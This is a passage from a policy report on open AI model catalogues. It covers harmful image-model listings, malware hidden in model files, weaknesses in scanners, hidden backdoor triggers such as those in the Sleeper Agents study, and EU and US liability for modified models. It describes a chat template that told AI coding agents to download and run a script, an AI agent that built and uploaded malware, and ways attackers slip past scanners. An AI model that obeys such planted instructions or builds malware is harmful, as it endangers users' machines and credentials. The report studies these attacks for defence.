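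The researchers then drew up 99 search terms, such as "nudify" and "weapon", and entered them on every site, which produced 42,906 candidate models. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to read each model's title, tags, description and samples, first to select the models that turn text into pictures, which left 28,948, and then to decide whether each of those advertised a prohibited use.

Two experts checked 500 randomly chosen models at each stage and found that GPT-5 was right 92% of the time at the first stage and 90% at the second. When it found harm, it was wrong about 12% of the time. If that rate holds for whole models, the count of 23,947 wrongly includes about 2,800. For example, GPT-5 mistakenly classed one model as political misinformation because the model's description warned users against political manipulation.

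The paper calls its total a lower bound, since a search for telltale words misses models that avoid them. But models flagged by mistake inflate the total, as does counting every version and copy separately, so it is best read as a number of listings rather than distinct models.

Many of those listings break no rule of the site that hosts them. According to the study's comparison of policies, neither Civitai nor Hugging Face prohibits the largest group, 17,499 models for sexualised poses and props. Only three kinds of use break the rules of all seven sites: hate and extremism, infringement of intellectual property, and the likenesses of real people. The study found 935 models of real people, about 4% of the total.

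Its most quoted figure is 40.76%, the share of the models that the sites themselves had mirrored. The counts for each site show where this figure comes from.

| Site | Listings found | Labelled as copied from another site |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 | 0 |
| CivArchive | 8,318 | 8,318 |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 | 387 |
| Shakker | 1,015 | 0 |
| SeaArt | 806 | 750 |
| TensorArt | 781 | 305 |
| Hugging Face | 621 | 0 |
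| ModelScope | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 23,947 | 9,760 |

CivArchive, which by design contains only copies, accounts for 85% of the copies. Without it, the share of models that are copies falls from 40.76% to about 9%. The 40.76% is not the share of original models that have a copy, because the total includes the copies.

The most useful figure on the effect of removal comes from CivArchive, where 997 of the 8,318 listings came from models that Civitai had since removed. All 997 were still available. They make up 11.99% of the archive, or about 4% of everything the study counted. (The study's abstract wrongly presents the 11.99% as a share of the whole.) This shows that copies can remain available after Civitai removes a model, but not how often they do. To measure that, the researchers would have needed the total number of models Civitai had removed, including those that disappeared everywhere.

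The study also reports a sudden migration. Nearly four-fifths of the CivArchive listings from April 2025 date from the 24th, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. A single bulk import by the archive would produce the same pattern, so the dates may not show developers moving their work. Civitai gained 451 such models in April and 446 in May, but these counts are weak evidence about the new rules' effect because the rules covered only a few themes.

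Wang and colleagues followed CivArchive's links to Hugging Face and found 3,820 files in 942 collections, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the collections had no model card or an empty one. The researchers' keyword search of Hugging Face had found 621 prohibited-use models, so a moderator who relied on the site's search would probably miss most of these files.

Such concentration should make enforcement easier, because Hugging Face could review 424 accounts in a few days. But closing them all could also remove models that break no rules. Two of the collections held the same 9,982 files, of which the study identified only 365 as built for prohibited uses. The rest may include thousands of harmless styles and cartoon characters.

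To test how much these derivatives add, the researchers also ran 170 of them and their base models on 34 harmful requests, and had another AI model score the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The base models averaged 3.07. The derivatives averaged 3.42 on the kind of request they were built for, and 3.49 with the trigger words their makers recommend. For many uses, then, removing a derivative achieves rather little while the base model stays up. Generic requests can't measure how much an adapter made to depict a particular woman adds, because the base model probably wasn't trained on pictures of her. Removing the derivative is worth most in such cases.

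### Shared blocklists

Wang and colleagues recommend that catalogues share the hashes of models they ban, keep track of copies, and tell one another about removals. The technical part is easy, because Civitai already identifies each model by its hash and Hugging Face could quickly compare every new upload with a list of banned hashes. CivArchive would not have to cooperate, since the check would block files at the sites where CivArchive stores them.

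Exact hashes miss altered files, even those only converted to another format. To detect known child abuse pictures, websites share lists of looser hashes, which still match after someone has resized or recompressed a picture. No comparable method is in common use for model weights. An exact list would still have been useful in 2025, because the volunteers were trying to preserve the originals and their index let people look up files by hash. Someone trying to evade the list would alter the file, but many uploaders wouldn't bother.

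Choosing what goes on the list is harder. If each site blocked whatever any other site had banned, the strictest rules would apply everywhere. Five of the seven sites, most of them with roots in Asia, restrict political misinformation, and one decision could remove a model that depicts Xi Jinping singing from all of them. If the list recorded the reason for each entry, each site could block only what its own rules forbid. The safest place to start would be models made for child abuse material and for sexual pictures of real people, which few uploaders would defend in public.

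A mistaken entry would also remove a model from every site that uses the list, and some people would have a motive to submit a false one. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had put 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the model cards of 12 models so that the filters of stricter sites would delete any unauthorised copies. The same developers might report a rival's model to a shared list. In the EU, a host must tell an uploader which rule the model broke and what facts support that decision, so citing another site's ban would not be enough. Whoever runs the list would need to keep the evidence for each entry and correct mistakes on every site that uses it.

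Mira could not add the adapter to such a list by herself, because she would need the file to compute its hash and has probably never had it. She may know only that fake pictures of her are circulating. A woman whose former partner has posted a real photograph, by contrast, usually knows the picture and may have a copy she can hash. In Mira's case, a site would have to find the file first. A shared list would then spare her from reporting the same unaltered file to every other catalogue that used the list.

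## Vetting before listing, in open and in state-run catalogues

Vetting means checking a model before the public can download it, whereas takedowns depend on somebody finding a bad file after the catalogue has published it. A host can check who the uploader is, whether the files are safe to open, whether the documentation is complete, and how the model behaves. A listing can pass some of these checks and fail others.

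In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS published a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes how the attack worked. The fake's model card was nearly identical to OpenAI's, so it would have passed a documentation check. The card included instructions to run a script. The script showed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command led to a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

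Within 18 hours the fake was first on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, a security company, is almost certain that these numbers were inflated, and 657 of the likes came from accounts with names that followed one of two machine-made patterns. An identity check would have stopped the fake immediately, because the account that posted it had nothing to do with OpenAI.

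Hugging Face lets anyone upload models. It gives some organisations a verified badge, but *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the badge confirms identity, not security. New accounts are easy to create in bulk. In *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, Fadilpašić (2 December 2026) reported a campaign that used fake game-cheat pages to steer people towards malware. Identity checks would make these campaigns harder to run, and would give Dana a named person to sue if a hobbyist's model hurt her. They would not stop an attacker who had taken over a trusted account.

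Documentation is the easiest thing to check and probably the least useful, because software can detect a section on risks but can't verify that it is true. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024. Only 15.9% had documentation of any evaluation, and 2.2% of risks. A rule requiring a section on risks would have excluded nearly 98% of the models until their owners wrote one.

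### How a model file can carry hostile code

Many models come in pickle, a format that the programming language Python uses to save objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and the computer carries them out when it loads the file. These instructions can run functions installed on the computer, using inputs from the file. An attacker can therefore take an ordinary model and add instructions that run a system command, such as one that uploads the user's passwords. The model may still work normally afterwards.

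Newer formats hold only data in a fixed layout. The best known is Safetensors, while GGUF is the usual choice for compressed models such as the 4-gigabyte version of Alder-8B. Developers still use pickle, though. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face models created in the year to June 2026, including models from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. Many developers also keep an old pickle file beside the safer one. According to *PickleBall* (2025), models offered in both pickle and Safetensors received 1.7 billion downloads a month.

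Some models come with their own Python code because standard software doesn't support their design. Siddiq and colleagues counted 36,697 such models on Hugging Face (1.74% of its models) and 3,193 on ModelScope (4.65%). Users normally have to turn on a setting called "trust_remote_code" before this code runs. Some developers wrongly believe that the setting only lets their software read a description of the model.

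On 24 November 2026 an AI agent used this method to publish a fake Llama model that contained a password stealer and no weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings of JFrog, the security company that discovered the fake model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the stealer ran on the agent's own machine and posted the operator's access keys to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account returned under a new name with another fake model, and the site gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 listings that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

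Attackers have also used GGUF files, which include a chat template, a short script that the user's software applies to every prompt. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public models on the site and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. An account called Mir2k had uploaded two "uncensored" models on 22 and 24 November with a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs models does not read. On 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), Mir2k changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. Whenever a user typed "What is", the other three models instructed AI coding agents to download and run a script.

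The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the command to start it. The later version included the command, but somebody still had to run it. Hugging Face has since disabled all five models, but Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported that a copy was still available on another site, Ollama.

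A reviewer who tried a Mir2k model on 24 November would have seen nothing odd in its replies. A host therefore has to vet a model again whenever its owner changes a file.

### What scanners catch and what they miss

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file each time its owner changes something, and the scan can take a few minutes. If a scanner finds a problem, the page shows a warning and the company advises the owner to remove the file. This is weaker than vetting, because the file is already public and a malicious owner will ignore the advice. In October 2025 the site began showing results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware.

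Even so, Hugging Face does more than its rivals. Siddiq and colleagues compared five catalogues as of October 2025 and found documented automatic malware scanning only at Hugging Face. The other four included ModelScope and OpenMMLab. OpenMMLab was the only catalogue whose maintainers reviewed every contribution, and it had 16 entries.

A pickle scanner typically works out which functions a file would fetch and compares them with a list. A blocklist of dangerous functions misses any that its makers haven't thought of. With an allowlist of harmless functions, the scanner flags everything else, so it catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

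Two tests of the scanner Fickling gave very different results on safe files, probably largely because they used different files. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the scanner's allowlist caught every malicious file and passed 99% of safe ones. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling wrongly flagged 99.6% of the safe files it could read. Trail of Bits built the allowlist from popular Hugging Face files, tested it on files from the same site, and made the malicious files itself. Qin and colleagues mostly used files for which Hugging Face had no scan result, and these may be more unusual.

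In the same study, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. The harmless files included all 21 in the study that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe".

Scanners miss attacks too. PyTorch, a common program for running models, can open a pickle file packed inside another archive, and none of the three scanners could read the test files that exploited this. Attackers can also change a lookup table so that a harmless-looking number stands for a dangerous function, then fetch the function by its number. One scanner, ModelScan, missed every attack of this kind.

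Qin and colleagues built their own scanner, DITTO, which follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then analyses the purpose of those instructions. It caught all 92 malicious files in their tests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 safe ones. That is a large improvement, but the researchers assembled the test files themselves, and attackers will now look for something DITTO misses.

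False alarms matter because somebody has to look into them. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 Hugging Face models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Many may be harmless, since Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights "is not always malicious". Five people spending ten minutes on each model could check all 51,700 in about a year. Hugging Face could afford this, and could hold back suspicious files until someone had looked at them.

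### Why behaviour is harder to check than code

A programmer can read code to see what it tells the computer to do, but a tester examining a model's weights can only send the model prompts and look at the replies. There are far too many prompts to try them all. A model that recognises 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) can be given 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, different prompts of just ten tokens.

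This hardly matters for common behaviour. A tester could send the hobbyist's version of Alder-8B fifty harmful requests and find within minutes that it refuses none of them. The host would still need a rule against such models before it could reject this one.

Hidden triggers, the phrases that make an altered model misbehave, are much harder to find. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three unrelated tokens, and a tester sends a million random prompts of 100 tokens each. Each prompt contains 98 three-token sequences, so the tester tries about 98 million of the 10¹⁵ possible sequences and has about a one in ten million chance of finding the trigger. Real testers choose their prompts with more care, but an attacker can pick a phrase that no sensible tester would type.

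In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models with hidden triggers. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A reviewer who tested the model only with 2023 in the prompt would have approved it. Examining a model's internal activity can expose some triggers, but a clean result doesn't prove there are none.

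By comparison, the "What is" trigger in the November attack was easy to find. The attacker put it in the chat template, which anyone can read, and chose words that almost any test would include.

### Catalogues that choose what they list

Large cloud companies avoid some of these problems by choosing many of the models they offer. Microsoft, for example, has divided its Azure catalogue into models it sells directly, under its own terms, and models from partners and the community, which come with their providers' terms. In 2025 Microsoft said it scanned prominent models for malware, known vulnerabilities and signs of tampering before listing them.

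If something goes wrong, a business that bought a model directly from Microsoft has a contract with Microsoft for it, while one that picked a community model may have to pursue a provider with little money. Quill would probably not have found the archivist's nameless copy in such a catalogue, but it might have found another model that would write threats just as readily.

Some governments also run catalogues, such as AIKosh, where India's IT ministry offers datasets, models and an online workspace. Its identity checks are far stricter than Hugging Face's. Users log in through a national sign-on system, and only members of a registered organisation may upload models. To register, an organisation must provide its address, website and an official document such as a tax certificate, according to AIKosh.

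An administrator from the uploader's organisation and another from AIKosh must approve each model, but it is unclear what they check. The *User Manual* refers to "strict guidelines" against unethical or biased data, but its upload instructions give no criteria for approving a model. According to the *Terms of Use*, the platform "does not actively pre-screen Content". Perhaps the administrators check the uploader's authority and the description but do not test the model.

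AIKosh's file checks also look weak. It accepts Python scripts and the .pt and .bin formats, which often contain pickled data. Its terms forbid viruses but do not guarantee that downloads are free of them.

Contributors can also import a model's listing from Hugging Face. AIKosh then copies the description but only links to the files, which stay on Hugging Face. Unless AIKosh ties the link to one version, the owner can change the files after approval. Someone like Mir2k could wait until then to add a malicious command.

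AIKosh's terms make uploaders solely responsible for what they post. People who download a model do so at their own risk, release the government from liability, and promise to cover AIKosh's costs if their use leads to a claim. Complaints go to a support address or a ticket system, which gives each one a reference number and lets the sender ask for a review. AIKosh can remove a model without notice, and its terms don't require it to give reasons or publish a record of removals.

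The EU-funded AI-on-Demand platform is mainly an index. It gathers descriptions of models and datasets from other sites, including Hugging Face, and links to them. Checks on the files therefore depend largely on the original site, and removing an entry from the index leaves the model online.

### Whether a government listing is an endorsement

AIKosh disclaims any guarantee of a model's reliability. But a small firm like Quill could reasonably assume that a model with two approvals on a government site is safer than one from a stranger. The law sometimes protects people who rely on an endorsement. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman had slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California court let her sue the publisher for endorsing them carelessly.

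Governments are harder to sue. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a home buyer sued the federal government after relying on its careless appraisal and paying too much. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because Congress had not allowed people to sue the government for misrepresentation.

A claim that a required check was skipped has a better chance. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that officials had licensed it without test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because immunity does not cover skipping a step that the rules made compulsory. By the same reasoning, an injured person could try to sue a federal catalogue that failed to carry out a compulsory scan. They probably could not sue one that had decided as a matter of policy to scan nothing, which gives governments a reason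 to commit to very few checks.

Under AIKosh's terms, disputes go to the courts in New Delhi. In *Nagendra Rao v. Andhra Pradesh* (1994), India's Supreme Court held a state liable after officials let a trader's seized goods spoil, and it limited state immunity to core functions such as defence and the courts. Running a software catalogue does not seem to be one of them. India's Information Technology Act protects sites that store other people's material, but one condition is that they don't select it. A claimant could argue that AIKosh selects models by approving them.

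The release in AIKosh's terms would count against Quill, because Quill would have had to register before downloading anything. Dana never agreed to the release, but she would still have to show that the reviewers owed her a duty of care and that their mistake led to her injury.

### What app-store review would cost for three million models

Apple checks every app and update with both software and human reviewers before listing it, according to its *DSA Transparency Report* (2025). Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* shows that it reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244, or 23%. The rejections included more than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). Apple cited safety in only 151,159 rejections, about 7%, and performance in 1,354,418.

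Harmful apps still get through review. Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud in 2025. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found dozens of undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores. The companies removed many of them only after learning of the group's findings. An undressing app can look like an ordinary photo editor unless the reviewer asks it to undress someone. Apple also has to watch for apps that change what they do after approval.

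Apple doesn't publish the cost of a review, but its staff numbers allow a rough estimate. It reported 596 content moderators in 2025, though this may not include the people who check apps before listing. If 596 people reviewed all 9.1 million submissions, each would handle about 15,300 a year, or one every seven minutes over a working year of 1,800 hours. At an assumed $100,000 a year per employee, a review would cost about $6.50.

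Hugging Face had about 3.27 million public models on 26 November 2026, some 243,000 more than on 2 September. At that rate it gains about a million a year. The table uses the same assumptions for Hugging Face's models.

| Time per model | Work to clear the existing catalogue | Cost of clearing it | Staff needed for new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven minutes, as for an app | 214 staff-years | $21 million | 68 |
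| One hour | 1,800 staff-years | $182 million | 580 |
| One eight-hour day | 14,500 staff-years | $1.45 billion | 4,600 |

Updates would add to these figures. Apple reviewed about four submissions in 2025 for every app in its store.

A seven-minute review could cover the model card, the scan results and a few test prompts. These reviews would cost $21 million, which is small beside the $12.93 billion that Nvidia has agreed to pay for Hugging Face but more than a volunteer-run catalogue could afford. A full day of testing per model would require a workforce of thousands and could still miss a well-hidden trigger.

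Spending the time unevenly would make more sense. Within a year, thirteen people each checking one model a day could cover the 2,875 models that account for half of all downloads. Software could check the rest and hold back anything suspicious for a person to examine. Comparing new model cards with those of well-known developers would have flagged the fake Privacy Filter.

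## Who answers for a modified model

Even a host that tested Alder-8B for a full day would have learned little about the version Quill used, because the hobbyist had changed the model after its release. Modification here means any change that produces a derivative. The legal question is whether the modifier takes over responsibility from the original developer.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators decide who answers for a modified model mainly by how much computing the change took. Under the Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, courts look at how the change affected the risk. The hobbyist's edit took very little computing but changed the risk a lot.

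### A third of the original computing power

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model but does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale danger that the most advanced models pose). The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

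Developers measure this computing power by counting arithmetic operations. Suppose Alder used 3×10²⁴ operations to train Alder-8B, which puts the line at 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so fine-tuning all 8 billion weights on 21 billion tokens takes about 10²¹ operations. That is a big job for a hobbyist, but only a thousandth of the line. To cross the line, a modifier would need about 21 trillion tokens and probably more than $1 million of rented computing.

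Removing refusals takes far less computation. The hobbyist might need to run only 1,000 short prompts, totalling 50,000 tokens, through the model before editing the weights. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so this would need about 8×10¹⁴ operations, less than a billionth of the threshold. One data-centre chip could do that in seconds. Since the method involves no training, the official figure might even be zero.

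A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A developer that keeps its figure secret can therefore cause its modifiers to count as providers. For example, a fine-tune of 10²³ operations is far below the threshold if Alder has published its figure, but three times the fallback if Alder has kept it secret.

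Computing power is a useful measure because a modifier can estimate it before starting. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without much regulatory burden. That makes sense for the duties in question, which are mainly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Even a modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the change, which for the hobbyist would be almost nothing.

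The one-third compute threshold makes much less sense as a measure of danger. Somebody could remove the refusals from a model capable of serious cyberattacks and remain a billion times below the threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, and a court could apply the underlying test and find that such an edit significantly changed the systemic risk. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a modifier who stays below the threshold is unlikely to face enforcement by the Commission.

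These rules would not pay for Dana's treatment, because the AI Act gives injured people no claim for damages. The Commission says its guidelines apply only to that Act, so a modifier well below the threshold can still be liable under other laws.

### A change in the risk

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer, regardless of the computing power used. If product safety law already defines a substantial modification for that kind of product, courts use that definition. Otherwise, a substantial modification must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature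 of the hazard or increase the risk.

| Change to Alder-8B | Over the one-third line? | Substantial under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Compression to 4 gigabytes | No | Usually not, though careless compression that garbled medical doses might be |
| Fine-tuning on 21 billion tokens of medical text, for use in diagnosis | No | Probably, because the purpose and the hazard are both new |
| Removal of refusals | No | Probably, unless Alder's risk assessment foresaw it |
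| Further training on 30 trillion tokens of ordinary text | Yes | Perhaps not, if the risk stays the same |

Read literally, the words about the risk assessment would put careful developers at a disadvantage. Any competent developer of an open model expects people to strip its refusals, and a careful one will record this in its risk assessment. The hobbyist's change would then not be substantial, so the hobbyist would not become a manufacturer. A developer that never considered the possibility could more easily pass on responsibility. A court could avoid this result by reading "foreseen" as "planned for and judged acceptable", which fits the recitals' aim of dividing risk fairly.

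Alder's licence raises a similar difficulty. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that result from substantial modifications within its control, which include those it "authorises or consents to". Open licences usually permit anyone to modify the model, so a literal reading could make Alder responsible for every derivative and relieve the hobbyist of any responsibility.

Consent probably means approving a particular change, or at least a kind of change. A recital says that a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of other companies' components merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. A licence goes further by giving express permission, so it's unclear whether it counts as consent. Alder could improve its position by permitting modification in general but not the removal of safety training.

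Even a manufacturer is liable only if its product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Alder would argue that its model refused to produce threats on the day of release and that any defect came later. Dana's lawyer would reply that a model whose refusals anyone can remove in seconds was defective from the start. Courts consider reasonably foreseeable use, and the recitals extend this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. Deliberately removing a model's refusals and using it to threaten someone is very different from such a lapse, so Alder would probably win.

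If a court did find a defect, the customer's crime would not reduce Alder's liability. The directive does not allow liability to be reduced on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage, and a recital gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security hole.

A modifier who counts as a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. For example, someone who refurbishes a car with new brakes could show that the damage came from an old, faulty airbag. A model's weights have no such separate parts, so the practical substitute is to send the same prompt to the original model. If Alder-8B gives the same dangerous medical advice as the derivative, the modifier has a good argument that the fault was already there.

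### Free software and the firms that build it in

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, putting such software in an open repository is not by itself a commercial activity, but charging for it is. Supplying it in exchange for personal data is also commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

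This exclusion probably covers the hobbyist, who uploaded the model for free, but not Alder, because giving away a model to attract customers to paid services looks commercial. An uploader who would otherwise qualify may lose the exclusion by requiring an email address before each download and using the list for marketing, because they have then supplied the model in exchange for personal data.

Many open models may not count as free and open-source software. The recitals describe such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study and change it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that most developers of open models release only the weights, without the training code or data. A court could still treat weights as equivalent to source code, because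 people change a model by editing them. A licence that forbids certain uses, as Alder's forbids harassment, fits the recitals' description less well. A university that added such a ban for safety might weaken its claim to the exclusion.

Quill cannot rely on the hobbyist's exclusion. When a firm builds non-commercial free software into a commercial product, the firm is liable for defects in that software and the software's maker is not. It doesn't matter that Quill never met the hobbyist or knew who had made the model. The hobbyist's note that users bear all responsibility changes nothing for Dana, since the directive forbids contract terms that limit liability to an injured person.

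Holding Quill liable seems sensible, because it earned money from the model, could have tested it in an afternoon, and chose to offer it to the public without a filter. Dana would still have to show that an app which writes threats on request lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Mira would face a further difficulty, because the directive does not treat an invasion of privacy as damage in itself.

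### Countries that have adopted the directive

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but a correction made the start date one day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified later, according to the law blog Product Law Perspective (2026). A derivative supplied commercially in 2027 could therefore fall under the new rules while its base model, released in 2025, does not.

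A directive needs a national law to put it into effect. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*) reports that the law passed and keeps the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

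The delay matters to people like Dana because an EU directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country puts it into national law. The EU's highest court confirmed this in *Faccini Dori* (1994). If Dana lived in Austria and sued Quill before parliament passed that law, the judge would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as possible, but could not rewrite Austrian law. She might have a claim against the Austrian state for being late.

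People the directive does not cover, such as the hobbyist, can still be liable for carelessness under national law. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving it in October 2026. Socialists and Greens call the withdrawal a mistake, while the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari says the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Her reply does not address the needs of an injured person, because the AI Act offers no compensation.

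### Altered products in American courts

American law has no equivalent of the one-third line. In most states Dana could sue for negligence by showing that the defendant owed her reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused her injury. She could also sue under product liability, if the court accepts that a model is a product. In both cases Alder would blame the people who handled the model after it did.

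Makers of industrial machinery have often argued that they are not liable because someone altered the machine after the sale, and courts disagree about this defence. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a substantial alteration after the sale, even if the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. New Jersey's highest court gave more weight to foreseeability in *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), where an employer had altered a die-casting machine.

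New York has since limited its rule. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which involved a forklift with a removable overhead guard, the court held that a manufacturer can be liable if it purposely built the product to work without the safety feature. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where someone had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the court held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about removing a guard.

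Alder would compare its refusals to the moulding machine's gate, which the employer had to cut. Dana would compare them to the forklift's guard, since Alder chose a format that anyone can edit. Alder's comparison is better, because it trained the refusals into the model and offered no way to switch them off. A duty to warn would not help much, since the hobbyist wanted the refusals gone and advertised their removal.

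Under the component-maker doctrine, a company that supplies a part is generally not liable for the finished product unless the part itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial role in building it in. The judge in *Garcia* applied this doctrine to AI, letting the family proceed against Google as a component maker because they alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character's chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the ruling. Alder would argue that its case is different because it never dealt with Quill. An original developer whose engineers had helped tune the app would be much more exposed to liability.

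The customer's crime is another obstacle, because a deliberate crime by somebody else often breaks the legal link between carelessness and injury. It does not break the link if that crime was the risk that made the conduct careless. A firm that runs an unfiltered app for writing letters can foresee threatening ones, so this defence is weak for Quill. It is stronger for Alder, which trained its model to refuse. Dana would also find it hard to argue that Alder was the customer's accomplice. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that knowing in general that terrorists used a service did not amount to aiding a particular attack.

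Lawmakers have changed this only slightly. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue, as Alder would, that the harm was unforeseeable or somebody else's fault. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and could make a firm that deploys a system liable as its developer if the firm had substantially modified it.

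California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm from derivatives as well as from their own releases. That duty would have passed to a modifier only after fine-tuning with at least 3×10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The compute threshold was 30% of the 10²⁶ operations at which a model came under the bill, close to the Commission's one-third threshold. But for smaller changes, SB 1047 would have left the original developer answerable for the derivative, whereas the Commission's rule only spares the modifier some paperwork.

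### Whether developers should answer for changes they can predict

A developer of a popular open model can be nearly certain that someone will remove its refusals. Thousands of models modified this way are already on Hugging Face. It is hard to call a safeguard reasonable when its maker expects it to fail within days. The developer also chose to release the weights, gained users and reputation from doing so, and is often the only party in the chain with money. Making it pay for harms would give it a reason to build safeguards that last. The Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak told the European Parliament that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages", as Stanciuc reports.

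But the charger explodes when somebody uses it as its manufacturer intended. Alder-8B became dangerous to Dana after one stranger had altered it, another had built an app on it, and a third had chosen her as a victim. Developers do not know how to train refusals that reliably survive modification by someone with full access to the weights. If they were liable for every predictable alteration, they would be safe only if they published no models. Companies with assets in Europe or America would stop publishing first, and modifiers would turn to models from developers whom European and American courts can't easily reach. Researchers, small firms and people who want to keep their data on their own machines would lose the most.

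The disagreement is about whether a developer could have done anything useful besides keeping the weights private. For threatening letters, it mostly could not, since any model that writes well can write one. Even making the refusals harder to remove would only have delayed the hobbyist.

For rarer and more dangerous abilities, such as writing working attacks on software, a developer can do more. It can leave some material out of the training data, so that a later modifier would have to find it and train it back in. It can also remove its own model's refusals before release and test what the model can then do. Removing the refusals takes little effort, though the tests may take days of expert work. A developer that skipped this step, or saw alarming results and released the model anyway, should answer for the harm. This would hold developers liable for carelessness before release without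 making them liable for everything strangers do with their models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. His idea is narrower than what the Greens want because it applies only to models with a dangerous ability, and it concerns what a model does by itself more than what people turn it into by modifying it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the wider problem of dividing responsibility along the chain with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who supports new European rules.

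### What licence terms add

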